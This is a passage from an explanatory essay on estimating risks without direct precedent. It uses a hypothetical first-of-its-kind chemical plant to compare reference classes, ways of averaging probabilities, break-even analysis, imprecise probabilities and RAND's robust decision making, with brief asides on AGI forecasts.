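For each class, the engineers then ask whether the causes behind its record still apply. The record of presidents never seizing power is much less useful if AI replaces the people who could have refused to help them do it. In the plant's case, a change might instead lower the risk. If two of the three accidents at first plants came from a type of valve that regulators have since banned, only one accident in 15 plants is relevant, and the rate falls to 6.7%. The engineers should also look for dangers that none of the older plants had. Suppose they find no changes of either kind and keep all three figures.

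They should report the whole range, from 0.1% to 20%, and say which class gives which figure. The 20% is the least reliable, because one fewer accident would have made it 13%.

If no class had seemed close enough, the engineers could have split the problem into parts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend this for projects without a direct precedent. For the plant, the parts might be a leak, a fire and a failure to contain it, each of which has a record elsewhere. Estimates made this way can still disagree. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escaped control, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

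Finally, the engineers adjust for evidence about this particular plant. Suppose it fails a pressure test, and plants that go on to have accidents fail that test four times as often as plants that don't. The odds of an accident then rise fourfold in every class, which raises the probabilities from 0.1%, 2% and 20% to 0.4%, 7.5% and 50%. The engineers should avoid counting the same fact twice. If first plants often fail this test, the original 20% already includes some of the extra risk, and 50% is too high.

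### Two ways to average

A town council will probably ask for a single number. The arithmetic mean of the three base rates before the pressure test is (0.1% + 2% + 20%)/3, or 7.4%.

The other common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so here they are 1/999, 1/49 and 1/4. Multiply them together and take the cube root:

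(1/999 × 1/49 × 1/4)^(1/3) = (1/195,804)^(1/3) ≈ 1/58.

Odds of 1 to 58 are a probability of 1/59, or 1.7%, which is less than a quarter of the arithmetic mean. Freitas-Groff's two overall averages for extinction from AGI differ by a factor of more than 100 for much the same reason.

The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the figures is right and each is equally likely to be the right one. Suppose two locals advise you about walking across a frozen lake. One says the ice has a 30% chance of breaking, and the other says one in a million. If you can't tell which of them knows the lake, your risk is about 15% and you should stay on the shore. The geometric mean of the odds gives 0.07%, which would be dangerous to act on.

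The case for the geometric mean is strongest when several people have each considered all the evidence and their estimates are noisy readings of the same quantity. In large collections of past forecasts, it has tended to be more accurate than the arithmetic mean. It also gives the same answer whether people update on new evidence before or after averaging. After the failed pressure test, the engineers would get 6.4% whether they each multiplied their odds by four and then averaged them, or averaged first and then multiplied by four.

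The arithmetic mean passes this check if the weights on the classes are updated along with the probabilities. With fixed weights, averaging the three updated probabilities gives 19%, but updating the original 7.4% gives 24%. The failed test was more likely if the plant belonged with the 20% class, so that class should gain weight, as the more successful rules did in Davidson's AGI forecast. Averaging the updated probabilities with the new weights also gives 24%.

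People still disagree about how to combine two experts' probabilities. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from the other and doesn't know whom to trust. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 3.2%. The essay favors the arithmetic mean.

Reference classes are more like rival models than experts who have studied everything, because the record of flammable-gas plants contains no information about first plants of a new type. The arithmetic mean therefore seems the better default, though it isn't a perfect fit, because the new plant belongs to all three classes and its true risk could be 8%.

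Both methods are also easy to distort. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest figure, so adding a fourth class as silly as the twenty-year curse, at 78%, would raise the mean from 7.4% to 25%. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low figures. A fourth class at one in a million would cut it from 1.7% to 0.15%, and a class at zero would reduce it to zero. With equal weights, anyone can also give a favorite class more influence by splitting it in two.

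### When the difference matters

Suppose a $1 million blast wall would prevent a $50 million loss if there were an accident. If the probability of an accident is *p*, the wall saves $50 million × *p* on average, so it pays for itself when

p > 1/50 = 2%.

This is the break-even probability, the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would avert. The wall is worth building under the 20% class but not under the 0.1% class, and the 2% class is exactly at break-even. The choice between the two averages also changes the decision, because the wall saves an average of $3.7 million at 7.4% but only $850,000, less than it costs, at 1.7%.

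For a $1 million wall, the choice of class affects the decision only if an accident would cost between $5 million and $1 billion. At $5 billion, for example, the break-even probability is 0.02% and the wall is worth building under all three classes, while at $4 million the break-even probability is 25% and the wall isn't worth building under any of them. The choice of average affects the decision only if the loss is between about $14 million and $59 million. It therefore makes sense to work out the break-even probability before spending months on the forecast.

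The calculation assumes that the wall always works. If it works half the time, the break-even probability doubles to 4%. A precaution can also pay for itself and still be a poor use of money, because the same $1 million might prevent more harm if spent on flood defenses. To compare the two, the town needs an estimate of each risk, not just whether it exceeds 2%. Beard and colleagues similarly defend putting numbers on existential risks because people with limited resources have to decide which dangers to work on first.

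### Keeping the range

Sometimes nobody can defend any particular weights. Even choosing equal weights means claiming that the classes are equally relevant. The alternative is to use imprecise probabilities, which represent uncertainty with a range or set of probabilities instead of one number.

Betting gives such a range a definite meaning. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens. If someone would buy it for 1 cent or less, sell it for 10 cents or more, and do neither at prices in between, their probability for the event is 1% to 10%.

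The statistician Peter Walley used this idea to change the rule of succession. Walley's method can add two virtual observations to the record, as Laplace's does, but it leaves open how many are successes. If an event has never happened in *n* trials, its probability on the next trial is between 0 and 2/(n + 2). For 81 years without nuclear use, that gives a range of 0 to 2.4% a year, with Laplace's 1.2% in the middle. The width of the range shows how much of the estimate comes from the prior. The method doesn't help with the choice of reference class, because someone still has to decide which trials to count.

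Using a range also requires a decision rule. A cautious rule judges each option by its worst expected result within the range. For the plant, going without a wall has an expected cost of up to $10 million, while building one always costs $1 million, so the town builds the wall. But under this rule, the decision depends only on the reference class with the highest probability. A more permissive rule allows any option that is best for at least one probability in the range, so here the town could either build the wall or go without it.

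The philosopher Adam Elga argues that people with imprecise probabilities can turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone puts the chance of an accident at 0.1% to 20%, and a bookmaker offers two bets. The first pays $19 if there is an accident and loses $1 if there isn't. The second loses $18.50 if there is an accident and pays $1.50 if there isn't. Each bet is favorable at one end of the range and unfavorable at the other, so the permissive rule lets them refuse both. But anyone who takes both gains 50 cents whatever happens. Defenders can reply that a sensible person would consider the two bets together, which works if that person knows the second bet is coming.

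### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, of the research organization RAND, developed robust decision making, a method that relies less on forecasts. Analysts using it look for policies that do acceptably across many models of the future, even if they aren't the best in any one of them.

The analysts begin by asking the people involved what they are uncertain about, what they could do and what would count as success. They then use computer models to test each policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They often measure regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. Next, they look for the conditions in which a promising policy fails, change the policy to handle them and run the tests again. They consider probabilities only late in the process, when people ask how likely the conditions for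 failure would have to be before they preferred a different policy.

The town's problem is small enough to work by hand. Suppose it could also install sensors for $200,000. These would give warning of nine accidents in ten, early enough for the town to build the wall then. If the chance of an accident is *p*, the average cost of this policy in millions of dollars is

0.2 + p × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50) = 0.2 + 5.9p.

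| Policy | Average cost at 0.1% | At 2% | At 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | $0.05 million | $1.00 million | $10.00 million | $9.00 million |
| Wall now | $1.00 million | $1.00 million | $1.00 million | $0.95 million |
| Sensors first | $0.21 million | $0.32 million | $1.38 million | $0.38 million |

The sensors are the best choice only in the middle column, but they are close to the best in the others, so people whose reference classes give estimates that differ by a factor of 200 could all accept them. A person would prefer building the wall now only if they put the chance of an accident above about 14%, and would prefer doing nothing only if they put it below about 0.5%.

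RAND researchers led by David Groves used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water in a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. Climate models gave different projections of the area's rainfall. The researchers found that the agency's existing plan did badly mainly when a drier climate coincided with less rain soaking into the ground and climate change cutting the supply of imported water. The plan became much less vulnerable if the agency saved more water early, kept watching those conditions and was ready to invest more, and nobody had to agree first on how likely a drier climate was.

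The agency had an advantage over forecasters of AGI because hydrologists have good models of how rain becomes usable water. A policy that performs well in thousands of simulated futures can still fail in practice if every model leaves out the same danger.

Critics also point out that an analyst can assume probabilities without noticing. Reporting that a policy succeeds in 80% of the simulated futures counts them all equally, though some may be far less likely than others. The result also depends on which futures are included, so people who disagree about which class to use can end up disagreeing about which futures to include. Adding a class with a 60% chance of an accident, for example, raises the largest regret for the sensors to $2.7 million, which makes building the wall now the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

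The sensors also have to work. If they warned of only half the accidents, the average cost at 20% would be $5.3 million instead of $1.38 million, and the wall would again be the more robust choice. Watching and responding suits dangers that build up slowly, such as water shortages, but is much weaker against a technology whose first serious failure could come without warning.
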